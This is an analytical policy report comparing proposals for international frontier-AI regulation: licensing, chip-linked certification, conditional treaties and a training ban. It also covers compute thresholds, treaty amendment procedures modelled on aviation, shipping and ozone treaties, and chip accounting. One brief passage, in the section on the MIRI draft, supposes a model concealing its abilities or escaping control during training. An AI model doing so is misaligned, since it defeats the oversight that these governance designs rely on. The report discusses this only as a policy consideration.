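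In one proposed design, each country's national authority would run three licensing schemes. The first would cover models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP. Before training, the developer would tell the authority its planned training method, data and hardware. The developer or a third party would then evaluate the risks, and the authority would regulate access to the finished model. The second would license developers based on their security and past compliance. The third would license data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips and bar them from renting computing power to unlicensed developers. A developer that wanted to hide a training run would need a data centre willing to risk its own licence.

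The organisation would probably assess results as well as laws. Trager and colleagues point to the FATF, which rates countries on 11 outcomes. Under a similar system, a government that copied the standard into law but hired nobody to enforce it would probably fail. Countries that could not afford their own inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, while keeping the power to punish. Outside monitoring might also make their certificates more believable. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), observed that passengers would have less faith in a lift's inspection sign if the owner of the house had done the inspection.

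A country without a certificate would lose trade. Other members would refuse products whose supply chains included its AI, and they could also stop selling it chips. In a stronger version of the scheme, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Sanctions would then apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare an ally would have to change its law. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch and could collapse if one important market left.

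Under this proposal, the organisation would not need powers granted by treaty. It could be an independent non-profit, because national trade rules would create the pressure to comply. That would make it quicker to set up, but it would weaken countries' legal obligations. A country that supervised its developers badly would lose its certificate without having broken a legal commitment.

The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. The great powers have diverging interests in AI, and some might use the organisation to learn about their rivals' most advanced companies. Leaving inspections to the home government reduces this danger, but the people who write the standards would still need to understand how developers build frontier models, and that knowledge could leak. Border controls also work better for aircraft than for software. The scheme leaves out AI that governments build for military or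 intelligence use, because arms control would take longer to agree. The paper recommended that governments settle the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit, but no AI summit since then has created even this civilian body.

### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also wants an international body to certify national regimes, but with a narrower sanction. An International AI Agency would certify and monitor countries, and under a Secure Chips Agreement only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. These are his equivalents of the IAEA and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear arms and relies on IAEA inspections.

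The same lever works inside each country. Only developers that accept oversight would be allowed to accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run, which Belfield puts at 10^26 FLOP or more. The national authority's powers would grow in steps:

- Developers would notify the authority of planned runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually perhaps need approval before they start.
- Security rules would tighten. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of protection for AI models, and in 2024 no developer met the third, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.
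- The largest data centres would give auditors anonymised reports on how customers use their chips.
- Independent testers, such as the AI safety institutes, would evaluate models, and regulators could refuse to let a developer release one.

A training run that broke the rules should stop, and the developer and data centre might face sanctions depending on how much each was to blame. If the national authority let such runs continue, its government would risk losing access to new chips.

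Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the existing network of safety institutes and the AI summits. It would start with joint evaluations, then agree on safeguards and monitor compliance, and finally try out inspections of data centres. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give countries without developers a reason to join. The Norwegian prime minister's comparison with the IAEA in September 2026 suggests a similar agency.

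Withholding chips is an attractive sanction because there are so few suppliers. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas the nuclear goods under export control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. A customs officer can also identify a shipment of chips more easily than a product designed with an uncertified country's AI. But the sanction only affects future supplies, so a country that loses its certificate keeps the chips it already has and may be able to finish the training run that led to the sanction.

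Belfield says his scheme depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous computing power. His case would be much weaker if developers found much more efficient methods or could spread training across many small sites. US policy has also become less favorable to the scheme since he wrote. At that time, an executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and testing under the June 2026 order is voluntary. The United States would now have to rebuild its own regime before it could credibly demand certificates from anyone else. Belfield also suggests a joint project led by the United States and its allies, but this would not solve the problem, because the agency would still need national regimes to certify.

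### Safety institutes that can call for a pause

The proposals above focus mostly on whether a government supervises its industry properly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) focuses more on individual models. It proposes a "conditional" treaty, under which developers may train above a compute threshold only while AI safety institutes are satisfied that the risks are acceptable. According to the paper, the treaty would need the United States and China to be effective, and would ideally cover public and private developers and both civilian and military models.

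The institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to measure computation. They or other public bodies would evaluate each model above the threshold at intervals during training, with access to at least some of its inner workings. They could ask the developer for a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model's risks stay below a set level. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management, since this work is more routine and usually reveals fewer secrets. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computing power each used. If the institutes found a risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure that development paused.

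This gives the institutes a much larger role than they have today, when developers can turn them away. Scholefield and colleagues describe an international network with authority to pause development, but they do not explain how its members would vote or which institute would decide if they disagreed. This matters in practice because access will be unequal. They cite researchers who expect that only the institute in a developer's own country may have the security clearances for the deepest tests. Other institutes would then have to accept its results, an arrangement called mutual recognition, and the network's judgement would often be the home institute's.

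The treaty also depends heavily on tests that experts do not yet trust to that degree. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's statement that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Small changes to the wording of a test can alter a model's score, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably cannot help someone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well is not necessarily dangerous. A government told to halt a multibillion-dollar project because of such a result would have reasonable grounds to object.

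The listed provisions include no penalty for a government that ignores the institutes. States are ultimately responsible for enforcing a pause, so the design is stricter with developers than with the governments that host them. The paper discusses trade and shared benefits as ways to attract members and describes them as the most promising incentives, but the treaty includes neither.

Some scholars doubt that any such treaty is feasible soon. Scholefield and colleagues cite Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, and Huw Roberts and co-authors, who point to geopolitical rivalry and the slow work of negotiating and ratifying agreements. These critics would rather strengthen the existing mix of forums, standards bodies and voluntary commitments. In late 2026, governments signed declarations but did not start negotiating a treaty, which gives the critics some support. Scholefield and colleagues accept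 that the public and politicians may act only after concrete harm, so they want mandatory incident reporting to begin before any agreement exists.

### An agreement to stop training

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, oppose frontier training even under supervision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 draft articles intended to halt progress, possibly for decades, until somebody can make superintelligence safe. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

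The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the government must report the run in advance, including the code and data, and training may begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. Companies could keep using existing models but could train them further with no more than 10^23 FLOP. Governments would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored facilities, and would restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train.

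A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate all this. It could test models, keep a list of permitted training techniques and order a training run to pause. In an emergency, its director-general could change the thresholds immediately, for 30 days. The body would have far more power than the international bodies in the other designs, but it would not be independent. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would appoint the director-general, and each council member could veto the body's decisions.

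States would still do much of the work. Each would pass the bans into law, find the chips on its territory and give a domestic agency the power to punish prohibited research. They would also watch one another with satellites and intelligence services.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons why supervision by national authorities would not be enough. The most basic is that even an honest, well-staffed regulator could approve a dangerous model, because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align an advanced system (make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend). Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training either, so a dangerous system may already exist by the time it is tested. Governments would then have to control how people used it as well as who trained it, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

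The draft also treats governments' accounts of themselves as unreliable, since a national authority might overlook a group of chips or its government might deliberately hide one. It assumes that the United States and China will each believe the other is cheating, so it includes foreign inspectors and up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any country, with access to a suspected site within 24 hours. It treats even one failure as too many, on the view that a single superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. The nuclear treaty, by contrast, has survived several countries acquiring weapons outside it.

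How persuasive this is depends partly on the danger being considered. If the main worry is that a model might help criminals attack hospitals, testers can look for that ability, and licensing makes sense even if the tests are imperfect. The case for a ban is stronger if a model might conceal its abilities or escape control during training. The argument about hidden chips applies in both cases, because any treaty with a compute threshold needs a way to detect training runs that governments do not report.

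The draft's own terms leave a serious gap, because the council needs consensus to approve a challenge inspection or to find that a country has violated the agreement. Both founding members must agree, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. These two countries have most of the frontier developers, and the remaining check on each is the other's intelligence services, backed by the article on "protective actions". That article allows any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project to act against it as a last resort, by means ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The council would review such an action but would not have to approve it beforehand.

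Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They list its drawbacks, which include lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of secrets through inspections, and monitoring powers that authoritarian governments could abuse. They call many of their numbers guesses. The plan also assumes that training remains the main thing to control. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by being run. Developers have since released considerably more capable models, and Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring becomes harder the longer an agreement is delayed.

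### Where to put the threshold

All four designs use training computation to determine which models they cover, because governments can measure it and developers can estimate it before training starts. The proposed thresholds vary widely. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scholefield and colleagues give its threshold as 10^21 FLOP, which is 100,000 times lower than Belfield's figure.

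| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | Moratorium, with annual review of the figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval by inspectors, then a ban |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24, as an example | National licence |
| Belfield | 10^26 | Notification, risk assessment and testing |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Left to the safety institutes | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable |

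Part of the disagreement is about whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. Belfield wants it to rise so that it always applies only to the few largest models in the world. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and he thought a run 10,000 times larger was possible by 2030. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^25 in a little over two years, so a threshold meant to control a given ability would have to fall.

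A low compute threshold soon covers many models. Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24 FLOP in 2023, when far fewer models exceeded it than do now. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 had passed it, according to Scher and colleagues, including some that anyone can download. A high threshold keeps the work manageable for a small authority but could miss an efficient model with dangerous skills. Scholefield and colleagues also report researcher Sara Hooker's criticism that the link between computation and ability is an observed pattern, not a scientific law. Scholefield and colleagues conclude that a threshold is a useful first filter that the institutes could combine with other measures.

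### One untested model under four designs

Suppose a developer is well into a training run that has used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than any of the proposed figures. The host state has joined the scheme, but its national authority has not tested the model.

Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, the company or a third party may evaluate a model, so the lack of a government test is not necessarily a fault. The national authority has failed if nobody evaluated the model or if the developer had no licence. Even then, the international organisation would judge the country's whole regulatory system, and one lapse might count for little in an otherwise sound record.

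Under Belfield's proposal, a national authority should receive a notification and a risk assessment before a training run starts, and it should halt a run that breaks the rules. If it does nothing, the international agency can withhold certification. In the early steps of the plan, the authority might not have the power to approve runs or require independent tests.

The conditional treaty is unclear about whether work on an untested model may continue. Its institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that the work may not continue without tests. But the duty to pause arises when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which they cannot do for a model nobody has examined. A government that wanted to protect its developer could delay the tests and claim that no duty to pause had arisen. The drafters could close this gap by stating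 that a missing test counts as a failed one.

Under the MIRI draft, the test makes no difference because the run is 200 times over the limit. The host state promised not to permit such a run, which is close to a duty of result. Any party that discovers the run must report it, and the host state must halt it. If another government complains, the host state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

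| | What the state did wrong | What the international body can do | What the state risks | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Did not enforce its licensing rules, if nobody evaluated the model | Withdraw the country's certificate | Loss of export markets, and possibly of chip supplies | The national authority decides |
| Belfield | Did not apply its rules on risk assessment and testing | Withhold certification of the national regime | Loss of chip imports | The national authority should halt the run |
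| Scholefield and colleagues | Did not have the model audited during training | Find the risk unacceptable, through the institutes | No stated penalty | The state must pause it once the institutes make that finding |
| Scher and colleagues | Permitted a banned run, tested or not | Investigate, demand the surrender of chips and call for sanctions, if the council agrees | Sanctions and, as a last resort, attack | Training must stop |

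The answers assume that someone abroad finds out. Trager and colleagues' organisation would depend mainly on what governments disclosed, unless members also let it keep a register of chips. Belfield's agency would have a better chance of finding out once its audits of data centres were running. Under the conditional treaty, the cloud company would report the run to an authority that its own government had designated, which may be the one that neglected the test. Scholefield and colleagues suggest inspections by an international institution, but leave them optional. Only the MIRI draft would put foreign inspectors at the site before training passes 10^22 FLOP. To avoid them, a developer would have to use a data centre that its government had not declared.

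Certification may also come too late. Frontier training runs take months, while assessing a whole country could easily take longer, and trade restrictions would follow only after that. A certifying body would probably reach its verdict after the developer had released the model. Certification might persuade the government to test the next model, but the outcome for the one already in training would depend on the national authority that had failed to test it.

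## How does an international standard become a duty on a developer?

Before an international standard binds a developer, experts draft it, states adopt it, and each state gives it legal force at home (transposes it). The national authority then writes it into a licence or an order, and the developer has to prove it complied. Existing treaties differ mostly in how quickly states can change a rule and whether a state can refuse a change that the others want.

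### From a draft to a licence condition

Suppose members of the hypothetical AI treaty want to require a new test of whether a model can break into a company's network without human help. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) would have panels and working groups draft such a requirement. These groups generally consist of experts from governments and industry, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and some of their subjects come from accident investigators' reports. An AI body would need a similar mix of experts, because most people who know how to run such a test work for developers or safety institutes. This would also give the developers' experts an early chance to weaken the test.

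States then vote on the draft. At ICAO, a standard needs a two-thirds majority in a council of 36 member states. The treaty determines how the vote affects a state that opposed the draft.

Transposition, or writing the standard into national law, can be the slowest step. A legislature may have to pass a new statute, or a minister may be able to issue a regulation under an existing one. The quickest method is a statute that refers to the international annex "as amended from time to time", so that changes to the annex take effect in national law automatically. The United Kingdom has allowed such references for shipping rules since 2015. This method gives up the legislature's chance to examine each change, and courts may resist it. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an American appeals court refused to enforce a decision that members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on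 ozone-depleting chemicals, had taken after the United States ratified the treaty. The court treated the decision as a political commitment and doubted that an international body could make American law. In the United States, an AI treaty that relied on automatic updates would need clear authority from Congress, and could still be challenged in court.

A treaty can also specify what the domestic law must contain. Under an amendment to the aviation convention, reproduced by ICAO, each state must require its civil aircraft to obey certain orders to land, and must punish violations with "severe penalties". Similar wording in an AI treaty could require states to make developers obey an order to halt a training run.

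Once the law is in place, the national authority turns the general rule into a specific duty. A licence might require the developer to run the current version of the hacking test and file the results at least 30 days before releasing a model. Licences are useful because the authority can usually change their conditions without a new statute, and can suspend a licence if the developer ignores its conditions.

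The developer runs the test or pays a laboratory to run it. The test report has to identify the model version, the tools the model could use and the test settings, so that the authority can repeat part of the work before issuing a certificate. A certificate for a car covers thousands of identical cars, but developers often modify a model after release, so the licence also has to specify how large a modification requires a new test.

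### Aviation: comply or declare the difference

The 1944 *Chicago Convention* gives states a lot of discretion in applying international aviation standards. Under Article 37 they promise to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) manages more than 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures, and publishes its standards as annexes to the convention. A new standard takes effect unless a majority of member states register their disapproval, normally within three months.

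Even then, Article 38 lets a state keep its own practice if it finds compliance impracticable or thinks a different rule necessary, provided that it notifies ICAO, which informs every other member. The duty to notify covers standards but not recommended practices, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*. A state may fail to declare a difference, which is one reason ICAO audits its members.

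Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, states must recognise a country's certificates if its requirements meet the international minimum, but may refuse them if its requirements are lower. An aircraft that failed to meet an international airworthiness standard when it was certified must have the shortfalls listed on its certificate, and it can fly abroad only with the permission of the states it enters.

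An AI treaty could copy this arrangement. A government that did not want to require the hacking test would declare a difference, and other governments would know that its approvals did not cover hacking. They could then test the model themselves or keep it out of their markets. But a model would be harder to keep out than an aircraft, which has to land where an official can inspect its papers, because people abroad can use a model over the internet or download it. The bigger weakness is that a host state could declare a difference on the test its leading developer was likely to fail. The drafters could limit this by allowing differences over methods, such as which laboratory runs a test, but not over whether the test takes place.

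An ICAO standard typically takes about two years to draft and applies about eight months after the vote to adopt it, according to a process chart from ICAO. States must declare any differences from the standard a month before it applies.

### Shipping: silence counts as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its present method after an older one failed. Under the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), an amendment took effect only after enough member states had formally accepted it. States adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Mostly, governments had not got round to the paperwork or had no pressing reason to do it.

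The 1974 version of SOLAS reversed the default through a procedure called tacit acceptance. A committee open to all member states adopts a technical amendment by a two-thirds vote, and the amendment then counts as accepted unless enough governments object before a deadline. According to i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974, as Amended*, an amendment fails if more than a third of member governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise, it binds every member except those that objected.

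A government can also accept an amendment but exempt itself from it for up to a year. Other states can refuse to recognise an objector's ship certificates on the matter in question, but they must continue to recognise those of a state with a temporary exemption. The United Kingdom objected to one of the 1992 amendments, and Panama had an exemption from part of a 1994 amendment until January 1997.

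A frontier AI treaty could draw the same distinction between a government that lacks the staff to apply a new test and one that rejects it. The tonnage rule would be harder to transfer. If governments hosting half of the world's AI computing power could block an amendment, the United States could probably do so alone. That might persuade it to join, but it would also let it veto any rule its developers disliked.

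Tacit acceptance works best when few governments care enough to object. IMO's plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from ships, which would set limits for fuels and charge ships for emissions, has been far more contentious. At a meeting in October 2025, some states proposed that the plan take effect only after governments explicitly accepted it. Many others supported them, while opponents insisted on the usual tacit procedure, according to the shipowners' association BIMCO (2025). The meeting voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year (DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025)). In spring 2026 the committee set up a working group to seek agreement before a session due to open on 30 November (IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026)).

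Governments had accepted silence as consent to rules on lifeboats and fire doors, but many did not want to accept a global charge on fuel that way. Some rules for frontier AI would be just as political. A government that might overlook a change to the format of a test report would notice if a lower threshold suddenly covered its national champion.

### Ozone: a majority can bind everyone

The 1987 *Montreal Protocol* gives individual states the least freedom to refuse a change. Its members can adjust the ozone-depleting potential assigned to each chemical, and the size and timing of the cuts in that chemical's production and consumption. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting. Members must try to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort.

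Under the Montreal Protocol, an adjustment binds all parties and normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice of it (the clause is reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*). A government that dislikes an adjustment cannot object or declare a difference, so it can only comply, break the treaty or leave it.

The changes can be as small as a few words. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowers a limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant chemicals, by replacing "three point one" with "two point eight". Members adopted this adjustment on 7 December 1995, and it took effect for all of them on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996), without any parliament having to ratify it.

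The voting rule protects large groups of states instead of individual ones. At first, a two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. An amendment reproduced by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among all other members. An AI treaty could similarly require separate majorities among states that host frontier developers and among those that don't. This would work badly if the first group contained only the United States and China, because both would have to agree and each would therefore have a veto.

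Members of the Montreal Protocol can adjust only the figures that the treaty lists. Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. At Copenhagen in 1992, members adopted both an amendment and a set of adjustments, and the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes that the adjustments bound every member. Members also needed an amendment to add global warming potentials to the list of adjustable figures, as the text published by the Government of Canada shows. Drafters of an AI treaty would face the same problem if they made only the training threshold adjustable and the danger later came from the computing power that developers use to run models.

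### Vehicles: one approval for many markets

A 1958 UN agreement on vehicle regulations covers the approval of products as well as the rules they must meet. Each member chooses which of the agreement's regulations to apply, such as those on brakes or headlamps. A manufacturer submits a sample to one member's authority. If the sample passes its tests, the authority approves the type and checks that the factory can keep making identical copies. The manufacturer then marks each copy with an E and the approving country's number.

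Every other member that applies the regulation must accept this approval without repeating the tests. If a member's officials find vehicles on sale that differ from the approved type, they notify the approving authority and can stop sales until the manufacturer corrects the fault. Since 2017, members have needed a four-fifths majority to adopt or change a regulation. The new or amended regulation then takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A country can stop applying a regulation with a year's notice.

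Countries therefore still choose which rules to accept but give up their own check on each product. This is risky because a product approved by one lax authority can be sold in every country that accepts the rule. The diesel emissions scandal showed this risk in Europe's related approval system. The United States never joined the agreement. There, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal officials check them afterwards.

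Mutual recognition would be attractive for frontier AI because a developer could go through one set of tests at home instead of thirty. The 1958 agreement also lets an authority provisionally approve new technology that does not fit the regulations. The approval applies only in the authority's own territory while members decide whether to authorise a wider exemption. A safety institute could use a similar procedure for a model that the standard tests could not handle, although a provisional approval would not confine a model that anyone could download to one territory.

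| Technique | Whom a change binds | How a state can refuse | Time from adoption until it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation annexes | Members that have not declared a difference | Declare a difference | About 8 months |
| Tacit acceptance under SOLAS | Members that have not objected | Object before the deadline, or take up to a year longer | At least 18 months |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | All members | Leave the treaty | About 8 months in 1995–96 |
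| Vehicle regulations | Members that apply the regulation | Do not apply the regulation, or stop with a year's notice | At least 6 months |

In this example, the Montreal Protocol was no slower than the aviation system, even though states could not opt out. So requiring less consent from states does not always make a system faster. Its main advantage is that the new figure applies everywhere on the same day. Much of the delay in all four systems is deliberate, because governments need time to change their laws and companies their products.

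### What belongs in the treaty and what belongs in an annex

All four systems keep their basic duties in a text that is hard to change and their technical details in one that is easier to change. Under SOLAS, for example, governments can amend most of the annex by tacit acceptance, but two-thirds of them must formally accept any change to the articles. Changes to the basic text can take much longer. The amendment to the aviation convention on orders to land dates from May 1984 and came into force in October 1998.

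A treaty on frontier AI should contain the duties that are likely to make sense for decades, such as passing a statute and having models tested. The voting rules, the ways states can exit and the conditions for recognising another country's approvals should also be in the treaty rather than an annex, because they determine how much power each state has given away.

The annexes would contain the compute threshold, the test protocols and the security levels that developers must meet to prevent theft of their models. A compute threshold suits a Montreal-style adjustment because it is a single number and works best if it is the same everywhere. Tacit acceptance or notified differences suit a test protocol better, because a national authority may have good reasons to use another method. The annex could define each security level and specify which models need it, and the members could separately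 update the technical measures for each level.

Existing rules and commitments offer some guidance on where governments could agree. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the American think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks, including US state bills, the EU's code of practice and companies' voluntary commitments. All nine expect developers to have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. These four expectations could become treaty duties without much controversy.

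The frameworks disagree about which models and harms to cover. American bills typically define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The frameworks also disagree about outside evaluation. Illinois has made it compulsory, but legislators removed such a requirement from the California and New York bills before they became law. The treaty should at least list the kinds of risk that an annex may address, even if leaving these disputes to the annex would make the treaty easier to finish. A government that had refused to regulate manipulation in the treaty would be unlikely to let a committee add it two years later.

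### Why test results are hard to compare

In February 2026 the international network of safety institutes published what its members had agreed about automated evaluations. They agreed on good practice, but did not set pass marks or create a duty to accept anyone else's results. There are many other documents. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) refers to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and describes companies that do not know which ones to follow.

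As of November 2026, mutual recognition was still a future plan. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers in China with contributors from several other countries, recommends that governments first exchange methods and run joint evaluations, then "gradually explore" accepting one another's results. It also assesses 24 countries using public information. Sixteen had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but fewer than 40 percent had them for adversarial testing and safety audits. Fewer than 30 percent had them for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. These are the writing group's judgements, but they suggest that many governments could adopt a standard well before they could check whether a developer met it.

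The World Internet Conference report gives several reasons why laboratories can reach different verdicts on the same model. They may classify risks differently, use different benchmarks or set different tasks for the people who try to make the model misbehave. They may also measure different things. Suppose one laboratory switches off a model's safeguards and finds that it can write working attack software, while another leaves them on and finds that the model refuses. Both results are correct, since the first measures what the model can do and the second the risk that remains for an ordinary user. If the annex requires only "a cyber test", one country could refuse to approve the model and another could approve it.

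A model may fail a task on its own but complete it when a developer connects it to a web browser and lets it try a hundred times. A usable test protocol would therefore have to specify the version of the model, its tools, the number of attempts, the state of its safeguards and the scoring method.

Publishing all of this creates another problem, because a developer could train its model on the test questions. An AI test can lose its value this way, unlike an aviation standard, which stays useful after manufacturers read it. The annex could include the method and the pass mark, while the safety institutes kept the questions secret and replaced them regularly. To compare results, the institutes would have to share the questions with each other or run the same reference model on each set to see whether one was harder.

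### What two years of delay would mean

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the length of tasks models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling about every four months. If this continues, task length will double six times during a 24-month amendment cycle, growing about 64-fold.

Twenty-four months is realistic, and it is the minimum in shipping, where SOLAS requires six months to circulate a proposed amendment, at least a year for objections and another six months before the amendment takes effect. Suppose experts propose a hacking test of one-hour tasks because the best models can just about complete them. By the time the test becomes binding, models could complete tasks that take 64 hours, or eight working days. Every new frontier model would complete the one-hour tasks, so the test could no longer distinguish a dangerous model from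 an ordinary one.

At aviation's usual pace, with two years of drafting and eight months from adoption to application, the factor would be 256. A Montreal-style adjustment that took 14 months from proposal to effect would reduce it to about 11. All these figures would be higher wherever a legislature had to write the standard into national law.

The calculation depends on the trend. If the doubling time were seven months, the factor over two years would be about 11 instead of 64. A model that can complete tasks 64 times as long is also not necessarily 64 times more dangerous. Different parts of an annex go out of date at different rates. If computing needs fall threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a compute threshold would be off by a factor of nine after two years. Members could correct that serious error with an annual vote, but the tests would need attention every few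 months.

### Committees, expiry dates and outcomes

One remedy is to let a technical committee change the annexes without waiting for all the member states. Similarly, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The change can take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. In three months, tasks would grow by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than one doubling.

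Governments would accept such a committee more readily if the treaty limited its powers. The committee might be allowed to replace a test but not drop a category of risk, or to move the threshold by no more than a factor of ten a year. Its members would probably come from the few countries with strong safety institutes, so other states would need a way to overturn its decisions. There are also practical limits on how quickly it could change standards. An ICAO working paper warns that timelines for new standards must be achievable, or the standards lose their value. If the committee changed a protocol every month, smaller authorities would soon be applying different versions.

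Developers also need to know which version of a protocol applies to them. Under SOLAS, changes to a ship's structure normally apply only to ships whose construction begins after the amendment takes effect, because rebuilding a hull is expensive. Copying that rule for AI would add the length of a training run to the delay before a new protocol applies. A developer can run a new test on a model it has already trained, so the latest protocol should apply to any model it has not yet released.

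Expiry dates would force members to review old rules. A protocol might lapse after 12 months, for example, unless members renewed it. If nothing replaced it, a government that wanted less regulation could block renewal. A stricter default would be safer, such as a ban on releasing models above the threshold until members agreed on a new protocol. Reluctant governments would then have a reason to negotiate, although they might refuse to sign a treaty with such a clause. Expiry suits emergency measures better, because a committee could tighten a rule at once for a few months while states decided whether to keep it.

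The annex could instead state the required outcome and leave the method open. It might require a developer to show that its model does not give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. This requirement would still make sense after 64-fold growth, and the developer could use whichever test was best at the time. IMO tried something similar in 2010 for the hulls of oil tankers and bulk carriers. It adopted broad goals for their safety and strength, and left the detailed construction rules to classification societies, private organisations that set technical rules for ships and inspect them. IMO's auditors then had to check the societies' rules against the goals, and confirmed the first rules in 2016.

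As the ship example shows, verifying a required outcome takes longer than writing it down, because someone has to decide whether a particular method achieves it. Two competent authorities might also disagree over what counts as substantial help, making mutual recognition harder. The international body could reduce this disagreement by publishing a list of tests it accepts as sufficient proof and letting its technical committee update the list. A developer that used a listed test would have a predictable route to approval. One that proposed its own method would have to convince the national authority, which might have too few engineers to challenge a weak argument.

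## How can states keep account of AI computing power?

A compute threshold only works if governments know who has enough chips to cross it and what the owners are doing with them. States have had a system for tracking nuclear material since the early 1970s. Each state without nuclear weapons keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and the IAEA checks them independently. States could count AI chips in much the same way, although chips have many more legitimate uses than plutonium.

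### The state counts and the IAEA checks

States without nuclear weapons that join the nuclear non-proliferation treaty must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The IAEA's standard text for these agreements requires each state to run a system to account for and control this material. The state divides its nuclear industry into zones called material balance areas. It records how much material enters and leaves each zone and how much remains, and sends the figures to the IAEA.

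The IAEA must make full use of the state's accounts, but its inspectors also take their own measurements. They can seal containers and install cameras to avoid measuring everything again at each visit. For each zone, the IAEA calculates how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. Some of that amount may be measurement error, so the agency has to decide how much missing material would matter.

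The IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into parts for a weapon. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium in used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to 12 months. These estimates help the IAEA decide how often to inspect and set a detection time, meaning the time it has to notice a step towards a weapon. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency accepted these detection goals as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

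According to Hiroshima for Peace, members of the European Union accept inspections by both the IAEA and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Under Euratom, plant operators report to the European Commission, which employs its own inspectors.

Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, founded a joint agency called ABACC in July 1991, through which they inspect each other. Brazilian inspectors therefore have to know the equipment in Argentine plants, and in August 2025 ABACC trained 12 of them on the surveillance systems used there (ABACC, 2025). The agency is small for its job. By its own figures, it had 98 inspectors and 75 facilities under safeguards in 2025, and carried out 119 inspections that year. A further agreement in 1991 brought in the IAEA, so other countries do not have to rely on the two neighbours' word.

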